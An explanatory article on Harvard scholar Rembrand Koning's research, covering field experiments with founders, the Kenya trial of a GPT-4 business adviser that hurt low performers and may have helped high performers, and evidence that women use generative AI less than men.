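# Rembrand Koning: research on entrepreneurship, experiments and who gains from AI

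## Career and research before generative AI

Rembrand (Rem) Koning is a scholar of strategy and entrepreneurship at Harvard Business School. He studies how founders learn what works, often through field experiments, and which people gain when a new technology arrives. His recent work concerns generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. It bears on the disputed question of whether cheap, widely available AI reduces inequality by helping those who are behind catch up, or increases it by extending the lead of those already ahead. Koning and his co-authors have tested AI business advice on small firms in Kenya, gathered evidence that women use generative AI less than men, and studied how startups use AI. The methods and questions in this research go back to studies he ran before ChatGPT existed.

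### Training and posts

Koning was a doctoral student in organizational behavior, the study of how people act within firms and groups, at Stanford Graduate School of Business. In his research statement from that time, in the school's student profile *Rem Koning*, he asked how better social networks between people and firms could improve "ecosystems", the webs of companies, workers and investors from which new industries grow. He reasoned that ties between firms magnify whatever passes along them, including knowledge and talent but also competition. He planned to test this idea with field experiments that changed the networks.

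He then joined Harvard Business School as an assistant professor in its Strategy Unit. According to a profile by the Innovation Growth Lab, which promotes experiments in innovation and growth policy, his early interests there were how executives build networks that let them learn from one another and how such networks affect growth in developing economies. He has since become the Mary V. and Mark A. Stevens Associate Professor of Business Administration, according to the lab's more recent profile, *Rembrand Koning*. He is also an associate editor of the journal *Management Science* and an invited researcher at the Science for Progress Initiative of J-PAL, a research network known for randomized trials of anti-poverty policies.

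Koning co-founded and co-directs the Tech for All lab. He presented its research at Northeastern University with Tarun Khanna, a Harvard colleague who works on entrepreneurship in emerging economies. They covered the frictions that keep useful technologies from particular groups, how firms can profit by serving people whom others neglect, and the "lost talent" that labor markets overlook. Many biographies, including Harvard University's, place the lab at the Digital Data Design Institute, now called the Harvard Business School AI Institute. The institute's *Events* page lists a Tech for All conference in March 2026, which the lab's researchers organised with a crop-science centre at the University of Ghana and a wheat-disease initiative at Cornell.

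Koning also runs the Conference on Field Experiments in Strategy, which began as a workshop, with Sharique Hasan of Duke University and Hyunjin Kim of the business school INSEAD. The sixth edition, in San Francisco in October 2025, drew 117 registered participants, about 40 of them doctoral students, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's *Can a Conference Be Experimental?* (2025). Researchers present finished trials and also pitch experiments they have not yet run, so that the audience can find flaws to fix before the experiments begin. The organisers scheduled the 2026 meeting for July in Washington.

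Koning launched Strategy for Entrepreneurs, a second-year MBA elective that combines case discussions with exercises in finding and testing overlooked startup ideas. Some of his teaching cases are about startups in women's health and mental health, two markets he regards as underserved. Like much of his research, the course is based on the premise that good ideas go unused for reasons other than their quality and that founders can learn to find them.

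### How a field experiment works

A field experiment assigns people or firms at random to different conditions in their ordinary setting and compares the results. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether having a mentor raises shopkeepers' profits. The obvious method is to compare shops that have a mentor with shops that have none. But owners who go looking for a mentor may be more ambitious than the rest, or better connected, or in trouble, and any of these would affect profits with or without the mentor. The gap between the two kinds of shop is really a sum:

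observed gap = effect of the mentor + difference that would have existed anyway

Better records can't separate the two terms, because nobody can observe the same shop in the same month both with and without a mentor. Random assignment gets around this problem. If a coin toss decides which shops get a mentor (the treatment group) and which don't (the control group), ambition, connections, trouble and even traits nobody thought to measure will be about equally common in both groups. The second term then averages out to zero, apart from chance differences, which shrink as the sample grows. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many shops.

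The difference in mean profit between the groups estimates the average treatment effect, which is how much having a mentor changes the mean outcome across everyone in the study. It supports a causal claim only about the shops that took part, in that place and year. That claim can be wrong if struggling owners drop out of one group more often than the other. If a mentored shop takes customers from an unmentored neighbour, the comparison also overstates how much mentoring would raise profits across the whole street.

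An average can also conceal a great deal. Take an invented case of 200 shops, half of them strong, with profits of $300 a month, and half weak, with profits of $100. The mentor adds $30 to every strong shop and costs every weak one $30:

average effect = ½ × (+$30) + ½ × (−$30) = $0

Strong shops gained 10% with the mentor and weak shops lost 30%, but a researcher who reported only the average would conclude that the mentor had no effect. Researchers call an uneven effect like this a heterogeneous treatment effect. They find it by comparing treatment and control separately among the strong shops and among the weak ones.

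Testing whether an effect differs between two halves of a sample takes four times as many participants as measuring the average effect with the same precision, because the margin of error on the difference is about twice as large. Such comparisons are also easy to misuse. A researcher who tries ten unrelated ways of dividing a sample, and accepts any difference that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, has about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference that does not exist. Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering a study, which means publicly recording what they will measure and how before they know the results. These points matter particularly for Koning's later trial of AI advice in Kenya, where the main finding is an uneven effect.

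### Advice, testing and how founders learn

The interest in networks led first to an experiment on advice. In *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?* (2018), Aaron Chatterji, Solène Delecourt, Hasan and Koning asked whether the advice founders get from one another about managing employees affects how their companies perform. The researchers first recorded how the founders of 100 technology startups in India managed people. Some had a formal style, with regular meetings, consistent goals and frequent feedback to staff, while others were more informal. The researchers then paired founders at random to advise each other in person, so chance decided whether a founder heard from a formal or an informal manager.

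Two years later, startups whose founders had been advised by a formal manager were 28% larger than those advised by an informal one, and 10 percentage points less likely to have failed. These are very large effects for a short series of conversations. But founders who had an MBA, or who had been through an accelerator (a short programme of training and support for new companies), did not respond to the advice. They may already have known what a formal manager would tell them, or their training may have made them less willing to take a peer's word over what they had learned. The experiment could not fully separate these two explanations.

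The study's main weakness is its small sample. With 100 firms split evenly, a difference of ten percentage points in survival is five companies, and the finding about MBAs and accelerators depends on even smaller groups. Founders were paired at random, but formal management was not randomly assigned. Founders who hold regular meetings may also be more experienced or more persuasive, and those traits could have affected their partners too. Because every founder had a partner, the study compares one kind of advice with another and does not measure the effect of advice compared with none.

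Stefan Dimitriadis and Koning studied in Togo why entrepreneurs do not seek out good advisers, despite their value. In *Social Skills Improve Business Performance* (2022), they gave a randomly chosen part of a business training class a short extra lesson on communicating and collaborating with new acquaintances. They found that the lesson helped entrepreneurs form more useful ties with their peers and improved their businesses' performance.

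Founders can learn by testing ideas on customers as well as by taking advice. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji studied one such method, A/B testing, in *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022). In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page or product and compares what they do. Suppose 10,000 people see each version, and 300 sign up from the first and 360 from the second. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide less than one time in fifty, so the company has fair grounds for choosing the second. With 500 visitors to each version, the same rates would give 15 and 18 sign-ups, and the company would learn almost nothing. Software has made these small field experiments cheap to run, but a young company with little traffic may still get few clear answers from them.

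The researchers followed about 35,000 technology startups over four years. They used data on the software behind each company's website to tell when it adopted an A/B testing tool, and measured performance mainly by visits to the site. Relatively few companies adopted such tools, but among those that did, performance improved by 30% to 100% after a year of use. Adopters also introduced more products, were better at finding and scaling promising ideas, and failed faster when the signals were bad. Failing early saves founders the money and effort they would otherwise have spent on a hopeless idea.

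The study's subject is experimentation, yet the study itself is observational. No one tossed a coin to decide which startups would get the software; the startups decided for themselves. What the researchers could do was compare each company with its own past, and set that change against the change over the same period at companies that had not adopted:

estimated effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

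The subtraction removes any fixed advantage, such as a gifted founder, and anything that affects all startups at once, such as an investment boom, but not other changes at a single company around the time it adopts testing software. A startup that has just raised money may hire a product manager, redesign its site and buy the software within a few months, and the software's estimated effect then includes the effects of the other changes. Koning and colleagues ran further analyses to address this, but no statistical adjustment is as good as random assignment. The estimate's wide range, from 30% to 100%, is another reason to trust its direction more than its size.

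In Innovation Growth Lab's *Building Collective Capacity for Experimentation*, Hasan looked back on the paper and argued that A/B testing "only made a difference" where firms built it into their strategic choices and used it to explore many bold ideas. A company that only tests the colour of a button should expect little benefit. On this account, the gain comes from a habit of forming ideas, testing them and acting on the results, which a company cannot buy with the software. This may help explain why so few startups adopted a tool that appeared so beneficial.

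### Who invents, and for whom

Koning's studies of advice and testing examine how founders try to improve a business they have already chosen. He has also studied how founders choose which business to start, and whose needs go unmet as a result. The best-known paper in this second group is *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021), written with Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson and published in *Science*. It examines whether the shortage of women among inventors affects what gets invented.

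The three researchers analyzed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 through 2010 to determine which inventions focused on women's health. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to have this focus than patents from all-male teams. The pattern held over decades and across areas of research. Female researchers were also more likely than male researchers to make discoveries that concerned women, which suggests that the difference begins well before anyone files a patent.

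Because few biomedical inventors were women, a moderate difference between teams has a substantial effect overall. Koning, Samila and Ferguson concluded that the gender gap among inventors is partly responsible for thousands of missing inventions for women since 1976. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard later made the same connection when it presented the Tech for All lab's work, and named menopause, endometriosis and menstrual health as subjects that inventors had neglected. It cited Linda Griffith, a bioengineer who drew on personal experience as well as expertise, as one of the exceptions.

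This study is also observational, and a trial is hardly possible because researchers cannot assign an inventor's gender. One explanation for the result is that women notice needs that men overlook. Another is that women enter specialties such as gynaecology more often for reasons unrelated to invention, and the study's comparison within research areas addresses this only to the extent that the areas are narrow. The estimate of missing inventions further assumes that women who never got to invent would have chosen problems much as women inventors did, which is plausible but impossible to check. Patents are an imperfect measure of treatments, because many never lead to a product.

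Products made for women can also struggle when most of their first users are men. In *Sampling Bias in Entrepreneurial Experiments* (2021), Ruiqing Cao, Koning and Ramana Nanda studied an online platform where companies launch digital products and where about nine in ten users were men. Products aimed at women grew 45% less over the following year than products aimed at men, but the gap shrank towards zero for those launched on days when unusually many women happened to be on the site.

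That finding complicates the case for testing. An A/B test measures what its participants prefer. If the early users who take part differ from the customers the product is meant for, a test that looks rigorous can steer the founder away from a good idea, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

Both lines of research could be applied to generative AI once it became widely available. A chatbot can give business advice to almost anyone with a phone, at any hour, so a shortage of good advisers may no longer hold founders back. It is less clear whether founders can use that advice, and the earlier studies suggest different answers. In India, the founders who benefited from a good adviser were those without formal training, which gives some reason to expect that AI would help the least prepared most. The research on A/B testing suggests the opposite, because the tool helped companies that already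 knew how to choose among ideas and act on results. The studies of patents and product launches both imply that whose needs the technology serves depends on who builds it and who tries it first, which is a practical concern because women use AI less than men do.

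## The Kenya experiment on AI business advice

In 2023 Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke, Solène Delecourt, David Holtz and Koning ran a field experiment in Kenya to test whether an AI adviser helps entrepreneurs who are behind or those already ahead. Human advice had helped founders without formal training in India. The researchers gave about half of 640 small business owners an assistant built on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released that March. They published the results in *Management Science* in 2026 as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. On average the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But low performers, those whose business performance was below the median before the experiment, did nearly 10% worse with it, and high performers may have done over 15% better.

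### The assistant and the comparison

With help from the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, the researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. Participants had to own a business, pass attention checks and complete three preliminary surveys. Their average age was 26, and 53% had finished college. Their businesses included food and clothing sales, poultry keeping and internet cafés. Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 322 of them to the treatment group and 318 to the control group, balancing the two by gender and past performance.

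The surveys began in May 2023. The researchers preregistered their analysis on 21 August, and four follow-up surveys ran from about the start of September to 5 November. About 97% of participants completed every survey, so dropout can't explain much of the result.

Participants used the assistant through WhatsApp. The researchers spent months refining its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources, find out about the business, and offer three to five practical strategies with steps for each. It was also to use simple English and avoid costly or high-tech solutions. With these instructions, GPT-4 would suggest that a shopkeeper raise money from relatives or a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than the venture capital it might otherwise have recommended. Owners could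 type a number to get more detail on a suggestion. A short introduction warned users that the advice could be wrong and encouraged them to describe their situation in detail.

The control group received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that entrepreneurs rarely read such material and that it seldom changes their results, so the guides served as a placebo. If only the treatment group had received help, its members might have reported better results to please the researchers, or thought harder about their businesses because someone was taking an interest.

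The researchers have given conflicting figures for participants' previous use of AI. According to the appendix of the published paper, 36% had used ChatGPT at least weekly before the experiment. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in April 2026, the same five researchers wrote that 80% had never used ChatGPT or any other generative AI tool, which would leave at most 20% who could have been weekly users. The 36% figure is more credible because it comes from the surveys before treatment, the researchers used it in a preregistered comparison, and weekly use was also one-third in an earlier draft. If it is right, many people in the control group could already ask ChatGPT for business advice, and the trial measured what a tailored assistant adds to that.

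### Losses, gains and their uncertainty

In each survey, owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month. Small firms' takings vary a great deal, so the researchers combined the four figures into one index after putting each on a common scale:

score = (reported amount − control group mean) ÷ control group standard deviation

The standard deviation (s.d.) measures how widely results are spread. In their main analysis the researchers also capped the most extreme 1% of amounts, to stop a few huge figures from dominating the average. The main published results are:

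| Comparison | Estimated effect of the assistant | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entrepreneurs | None detectable | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Low performers | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| High performers | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| High performers' effect minus low performers' | Over 0.20 s.d. | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. To correct for running four tests, the researchers ranked the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplied each by four divided by its rank. The high performers' result ranks third, so its corrected p-value is about 0.09 (0.07 × 4/3). By the usual standard of 0.05, the evidence for a loss among low performers is good, but the evidence for a gain among high performers is weak. The published paper accordingly says that high performers "may have benefited",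 while the magazine article presents their 15% gain as fact.

"Worse" here means compared with low performers in the control group, not with their own earlier results. Average monthly profit across the sample rose from about 19,600 to 25,800 Kenyan shillings during the study, and the two groups ended with almost the same average.

The February 2024 draft, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives the margins of error. Low performers lost 0.09 s.d., with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to −0.03. High performers gained 0.19 s.d., with an interval from −0.02 to 0.38. The two halves of the sample largely cancel out:

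average effect = ½ × (−0.09) + ½ × (+0.19) = +0.05 s.d.

The interval around that average ran from −0.06 to 0.16, which rules out gains as large as those in some earlier experiments on AI and writing, but not a modest benefit. The draft's central estimate was equivalent to a 3% to 4% rise in revenue and profit, about a third of what in-person business training achieves. The sample of 640 firms was too small to detect an effect of that size.

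The gain among high performers also depends on how the researchers treat the biggest earners. In the February 2024 draft, when they capped the top 5% of amounts instead of the top 1%, the estimated gain fell to 0.10 s.d., hardly more than its standard error of 0.09. The estimated loss among low performers grew to 0.14 s.d. and remained statistically significant. Otis and colleagues wrote in a revised draft that the assistant had shifted the whole distribution of results among both high and low performers, not just a handful of firms.

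The researchers had preregistered four versions of the index, two of which used a transformation similar to a logarithm, so that a change counts in proportion to a firm's size. In the February 2024 draft, neither of these two versions showed a clear effect on low performers, on high performers, or on the difference between them. The researchers had good reasons to prefer the untransformed amounts. Results under the transformation depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether to count in shillings or thousands of shillings, and firms reporting zero income become extreme outliers. They also wanted to study absolute gaps between firms. But the proportional results leave it uncertain whether "10% worse" describes the typical struggling business.

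In the other two preregistered comparisons, the assistant's effect did not differ detectably between men and women, or between frequent ChatGPT users and everyone else.

### From harder questions to different choices

The researchers' explanation for the uneven effect changed between drafts. In February 2024 they argued that low performers had asked for help with harder problems. They scored each question by how closely its wording resembled a question from a business in serious trouble rather than one from a business with few problems. A question from a shop owner facing bankruptcy scored near the troubled end of the scale, and one from someone with 20,000 shillings to spend on a second location scored near the other end. Low performers' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations closer to the troubled end (p = 0.10).

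An invented example in the draft shows how this could produce the result even if AI helped weak businesses more on every kind of problem. Suppose advice on easier problems raises performance by 50% for low performers and 35% for high performers, while advice on hard problems lowers it by 35% and 45%. Low performers bring the assistant hard problems three-quarters of the time, and high performers one-quarter:

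low performers: ¼ × 50% + ¾ × (−35%) = −13.75%

high performers: ¾ × 35% + ¼ × (−45%) = +15%

The arithmetic works, but the evidence behind it was thin and the argument had a gap. Low performers in the control group had hard problems too, so difficulty alone could make the advice useless but not harmful. A drought, for example, hurts a farm whether or not the farmer has a chatbot. For the assistant to reduce profits, owners had to act on advice that was bad for them.

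By August 2024 the researchers had moved to an explanation based on what owners did with the advice. Low and high performers had very similar conversations. In the published data, the median low performer sent nine messages and the median high performer eight, and both groups received a median of 15 suggestions. In the revised 2024 draft, the researchers used a statistical model to predict from the questions alone whether an entrepreneur was a low or high performer. It was right 49% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the more common group.

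Low and high performers described making different changes to their businesses. Among low performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and access to the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. High performers with access were no more likely to mention these, but they were 10 points more likely to mention the AI. They also used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which the researchers took as a sign of changes specific to the business. One owner started renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé. A car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

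A price cut is easy to make but can be expensive. An item that costs the shop 80 shillings and sells for 100 earns 20. At 90 it earns 10, so the shop has to sell twice as many to make the same profit. Renting out equipment the café's customers already want can bring in new income without reducing what the café earns on existing sales.

The researchers illustrate the idea with a stylised figure that sorts the assistant's suggestions by their possible effect on a business, from about −15% to +15%. Most are near the middle, with discounting on the harmful side and renting out gaming accessories on the helpful side. An owner with good judgment picks helpful suggestions and gains, while another owner given the same list picks harmful ones and loses. These effects are hypothetical, not measured. If this hypothesis is right, low performers must have been drawn towards the worse suggestions, perhaps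 because these are familiar and quick to try. A lack of judgment alone would not explain their losses, since an owner choosing at random from a balanced list would on average neither gain nor lose.

There is reasonable evidence that owners acted on the advice. Words in the assistant's replies were more likely to appear in an owner's description of business changes, even after the researchers accounted for the words in the owner's questions. The evidence that these choices caused the losses is much weaker. The researchers did not randomly assign owners to follow particular suggestions, and they analyzed the text only after seven preregistered survey measures, including management practices and innovation, had shown no consistent pattern. They searched for discounts and advertising using fragments of words such as "free", "offer" and "reduc", so an owner who had reduced debts could be counted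 as having offered discounts.

High performers in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising 55% of the time, more than low performers did with the assistant's help, so these tactics can't be a mark of bad management in general. They may still be wrong for a weak business with thin margins, but the study did not measure margins. The judgment explanation is plausible and fits the conversations better than the first explanation, but it remains a hypothesis that emerged from the experiment, which was not designed to test it.

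### Why other experiments found the opposite

In most early experiments on generative AI, weaker workers gained the most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. An AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% to 34%, while the most experienced changed little. In an experiment with 758 consultants, performance rose by about 43% among those who started out weaker and by 17% among the top half.

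Cruces and colleagues found a similar pattern in Argentina, in a trial that used the newer GPT-4.1. They asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations. With AI, the gap was 0.14 standard deviations, about three-quarters smaller.

In that trial the written answer was the finished work, so a participant could get the full benefit of a good AI answer by passing it on. A shopkeeper has to decide which of several suggestions suits the shop, find the money to carry it out, and wait to see how customers respond. Otis and colleagues think their result differs because the shopkeeper's task is more open-ended. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) surveyed the evidence in *AI and jobs* and found that over 70% of experiments had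 used simple, well-defined tasks. Results for complex tasks were mixed on whether low- or high-skilled workers benefit more.

But the Kenya trial differs from the others in its participants and outcome as well as in the openness of the task. The participants were self-employed, many had little capital, and the outcome was money earned rather than a grade or a count of completed tasks. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. Evidence from software development also suggests that the type of work alone doesn't determine who gains more from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite field experiments in which less experienced programmers gained more from AI, and a study of over 160,000 developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

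### Limits and ethics

Owners reported all the revenue and profit figures themselves. The placebo guides reduce the risk that owners in the treatment group exaggerated their success, but not the risk of errors from poor memory or patchy records. If the assistant led some owners to keep better accounts, their reported profits could have changed without any change in their real profits.

The follow-up lasted about two months, which is long for an experiment on generative AI but short for judging a business decision. Discounts and advertising cost money immediately but may bring in loyal customers only later, so the study may overstate the lasting harm. It could also miss the slower damage of a failed expansion. The results apply to owners recruited on Facebook who were willing to complete repeated surveys, and to an assistant with a fairly short prompt and about five minutes of training. Much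 stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and may give better advice, but owners still have to choose among suggestions and pay for the changes.

The assistant probably lowered some participants' income, and the researchers address the ethics of this in the appendix. The review board at the University of California, Berkeley had approved the study. Their main argument is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty beforehand about which group would do better. They reasoned that a trial with a few hundred people was better than letting millions adopt a harmful tool, or miss a useful one, without evidence. Participants gave informed consent and could stop using the assistant at any time.

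This is a good justification for starting the trial, since most evidence in early 2023 suggested that AI helped weaker workers. It is less useful for deciding what the researchers owed the low performers once they knew the results. They note that experiments often harm some subgroup, and they describe no compensation or follow-up help for those who lost income. Being free to stop also gave owners only limited protection, because an owner can't easily tell whether a bad month came from the advice or the market.

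### Advice to managers and later trials

In their article for managers, the researchers warn against judging an AI tool by its average effect. They recommend setting tighter limits for junior or weaker staff, giving the AI more information about the user's business, and providing human support for high-stakes decisions. A tool could also warn users about tactics that destroy profit margins. They suggest that managers look for uneven effects by checking who uses the tool, what people ask and receive, and whether the resulting decisions work out better for some than for others.

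The trial directly supports the advice to look beyond averages. It did not test the remedies, because everyone in the treatment group had the same assistant. It is also doubtful that the lesson extends to junior employees, because novices gained most in the customer-support experiment and an employee usually has a manager to catch a bad idea.

Bailey Klinger, who works on AI mentors for small firms, argued that the design of the tool deserves more attention. In *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised* (2024), Klinger compared the assistant to a brainstorming engine, which suits people who can already tell good ideas from bad. Klinger added that forthcoming work by Otis, which used a differently designed mentor with a similar population, had quite different results. An assistant that asked more questions and then recommended one course of action would rely less on the owner's judgment, but it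 would also do more damage when it was wrong.

Holtz told Columbia Business School that there is "some evidence" that human coaches can help people use AI advice well, but did not name a study. Holtz put the cost of the assistant alone at only a few dollars per participant. Coaches would add to that, but traditional training usually costs hundreds of dollars, so a programme could pay for some human help and still be cheap. Holtz thinks a few adjustments would turn the experiment into something that benefits the great majority of people.

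Anderson (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, registered an experiment in Kampala that gives half of a group of entrepreneurs a customised language model to help them understand their market and customers and generate demand. The trial was due to run from November 2025 to November 2026, with several rounds of surveys on business practices and performance. The tool has a narrower purpose than the Kenyan assistant and the follow-up is longer, so the trial could show whether a more focused adviser avoids the losses among low performers, provided the researchers report that group's results separately.

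## The gender gap in the use of generative AI

Women use generative AI less than men in nearly all the regions, industries and occupations that researchers have studied. Koning, Nicholas Otis, Solène Delecourt and Katelyn Cranney compiled this evidence in *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (2024), which draws partly on the Kenya trial. In a 2026 sequel covering about 319,000 people, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI. Recent US surveys suggest that women are now almost as likely as men to have tried a chatbot, but men use chatbots more often.

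### Surveys, websites and apps

Otis and colleagues searched Google Scholar for studies that recorded both gender and AI use. The first version of their paper combined 16 studies of 100,000 people in 26 countries, including Danish workers, science postdocs and Kenyan entrepreneurs. Women used AI less than men in 15 of the 16. The exception was a survey of technology workers in which women used AI slightly more than men, mainly because of senior women in technical roles. A second version covered 18 studies and 143,008 people, as Roberto noted in *Gender Divide on AI Adoption* (2025).

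The most recent figures come from the sequel, *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI Over Time*, by Cranney, Delecourt and Koning. It combines 76 sources from more than 100 countries (Ethier, *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging*, 2026).

People don't always describe their own behaviour accurately, so the researchers also used estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures traffic to websites and apps. Between November 2022 and May 2024, women made up 42% of ChatGPT's roughly 200 million average monthly users and 31.2% of users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to *WSJ* (DrWeb's Domain, 2025), a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Women accounted for 27.2% of downloads of the ChatGPT phone app between May 2023 and November 2024.

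Fewer women than men are online worldwide, so part of the gap in ChatGPT use reflects internet access. If equal numbers were online, women's 42% share would mean they used ChatGPT at about 72% of men's rate (42 ÷ 58).

### The size of the gap

Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women use AI. There are several correct ways to describe the difference:

gap in percentage points = 50% − 40% = 10 points

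women compared with men = (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 20% less likely

men compared with women = (50 − 40) ÷ 40 = 25% more likely

If only 20% of men and 10% of women used AI, the gap would still be 10 percentage points, but women would be 50% less likely than men to use it.

In the 2026 sequel, the gap is 8.5 percentage points. Women were 18% less likely than men to use AI or, equivalently, men were 22% more likely than women to use it. Ethier's headline uses the 22% figure.

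The 18-study version also contains a figure of 22%, but that figure compares odds. *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* (Jackson, 2025) reports that women had 22% lower odds of using AI across 12 of the studies. Odds are the number of people who use AI divided by the number who don't. In the invented example, men's odds are 1 (50 ÷ 50) and women's are 0.67 (40 ÷ 60), so women have 33% lower odds although they are only 20% less likely to use AI. The sequel's percentages work out to 29% lower odds, but that doesn't mean the gap has grown, because the two versions draw on different collections of surveys.

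The surveys also differ in date and in what they count as use, so 47.8% and 39.3% are averages across studies, not estimates for men and women worldwide. Ethier reports that the relative gap narrowed and then stalled at around 16% from early 2025.

### Does equal access close the gap?

Women might use AI less because fewer of them have had the chance to try it. The researchers tested this in Kenya by offering 17,541 Facebook users the chance to try ChatGPT and explaining how to get it. Women were still 12% less likely than men to use it, according to *Are Women Missing Out on AI*, Alice Evans's essay on the first version of the paper. Jackson, writing about the second version, gives 13.1%.

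Evans and Jackson report only these relative gaps, not the percentages of women and men who took up the offer. If 60% of men took it up, a gap of 13.1% would mean that about 52% of women did. If only 10% of men did, the figure for women would be 8.7%, a difference of little more than one percentage point.

The researchers also found that women business owners in the Kenya trial were 14% less likely than men to ask the WhatsApp assistant for advice. This evidence is weaker because far fewer people took part.

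Both results suggest that access alone doesn't close the gap. They don't measure how much access contributes to it, because that would require comparing people who received the offer with similar people who did not. Otis and colleagues wrote in one version of the abstract that access was "equalized" and in another that it was "improved". "Improved" is more accurate, because an offer of ChatGPT doesn't give anyone the time or mobile data to use it. Everyone in the larger test was already on Facebook, so it provides little evidence about women without internet access.

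### Why women use AI less

Differences in the jobs men and women do can't fully explain the gender gap in AI use. The economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers for *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* and found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have tried ChatGPT in their jobs. The gap persisted among coworkers who did similar tasks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that across 35 European countries in 2024, the gap in use at work was 4.1 percentage points and was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to generative AI.

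Knowledge appears to matter more. *The gen AI gender gap*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, reports a US household survey in which 50% of men and 37% of women used generative AI. Self-rated knowledge of the technology accounted for three-quarters of the difference. But people learn about AI by using it, so women may know less because they use it less. Self-ratings also reflect confidence, not only knowledge.

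*Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?* offers the most detailed evidence on attitudes. Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) surveyed 595 students at a leading business school in Norway between November 2023 and April 2024. The students were all on the same programme and most of their courses were compulsory, so choice of subject can't explain the differences between men and women.

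| Norwegian students who … | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI occasionally or all the time | 75.7% | 60.7% |
| Have a paid account | 23.3% | 10.7% |
| Keep trying if the first answer is not what they wanted | 71% | 55% |
| Disagree that using AI as a learning aid is cheating | 88% | 77% |
| Disagree that using AI for course assignments is cheating | 64% | 50% |
| Would use AI if the course allowed it | 87.3% | 82.8% |
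| Would use AI if the course banned it | 66.7% | 45.6% |

The first row shows how easily relative gaps can be misreported. Carvajal and colleagues wrote that men were 25% more likely than women to be frequent users. Evans reported this as women being 25% less likely, but the correct figure is 20%.

The gap in use was no longer statistically significant once Carvajal and colleagues accounted for all the attitudes and experiences they had measured. This result has the same weakness as the finding on knowledge, because students who rarely use AI have less reason to become persistent or comfortable with it.

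The last two rows are stronger evidence because they come from an experiment. The researchers randomly assigned students to read about a hypothetical course that either allowed or banned AI, then asked whether they would use it. The ban reduced intended use by about 21 points among men and 37 among women. The experiment doesn't show whether women responded more strongly because they were more worried about punishment, more troubled by cheating or more willing to follow rules.

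Lack of skill doesn't explain why women used AI less than men among the best students. Men were 34% more successful at writing prompts on average, but in the top fifth by admission grade, women succeeded 46% of the time and men 39%. These women still used AI only about half as much as the men in that group. Only 328 students gave a valid grade, so the top fifth is a small group.

Employers may also treat men and women differently. In a US survey by Lean In, a group that campaigns for women at work, 37% of men and 30% of women said their manager encouraged them to use AI. Among those who had used it on the job, 23% of men and 18% of women had received praise for doing so.

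Koning has emphasised the fear of being judged. In an article based on an interview with Koning, and quoted by Roberto, the journalist Michael Blanding wrote that women have ethical concerns about the tools and may expect to be judged harshly at work for relying on them. As a remedy, Koning proposes a workplace where everybody "feels they can participate and try these tools and won't be judged", as quoted in The Persistent's *Can We Please Stop Shaming Women On AI Once and for All?*.

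Delecourt was more cautious in an interview with Charter, a publication about the workplace. She suggested that women may see AI as a male technology, have less time to experiment or feel guilty about using it, but stressed that this was speculation and "not something we have shown in the paper". It would take an experiment to distinguish between these explanations, and each would need a different response. Delecourt recommended that companies run A/B tests of possible remedies, such as offering free access or presenting the tool differently.

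### Could the gap reinforce itself?

The four researchers warn that women's lower use could make AI systems serve women less well. If companies train AI on data from its users and most users are men, the data will contain less about women's preferences and needs. The systems may then be less useful for tasks women do more often, which would give women even less reason to use them. The reasoning resembles Koning's work on patents, where the shortage of women inventors affected whose health needs inventions addressed.

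The researchers measured only the first step, that women use AI less. Women's conversations are then probably underrepresented in user data, but companies also train language models on vast amounts of text from books and websites, so the effect on the finished system could be small. The researchers argue by analogy that such data make AI less useful to women, citing racial disparities in the performance of earlier AI systems and the study by Cao, Koning and Nanda in which products for women struggled on a platform full of men. The last step, that women would then use AI even less, is conjecture. In the abstract, the researchers accordingly call the cycle a risk.

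The overall gap has narrowed since 2024. A strong cycle of this kind should have widened it, so any such effect has been weaker than whatever has led more women to use AI.

According to Jackson, the researchers also wrote that a persistent 25% gap could cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars in lost productivity. This assumes that women who took up AI would become more productive, but the assistant in the Kenya trial had no detectable average benefit.

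### From trying AI to using it often

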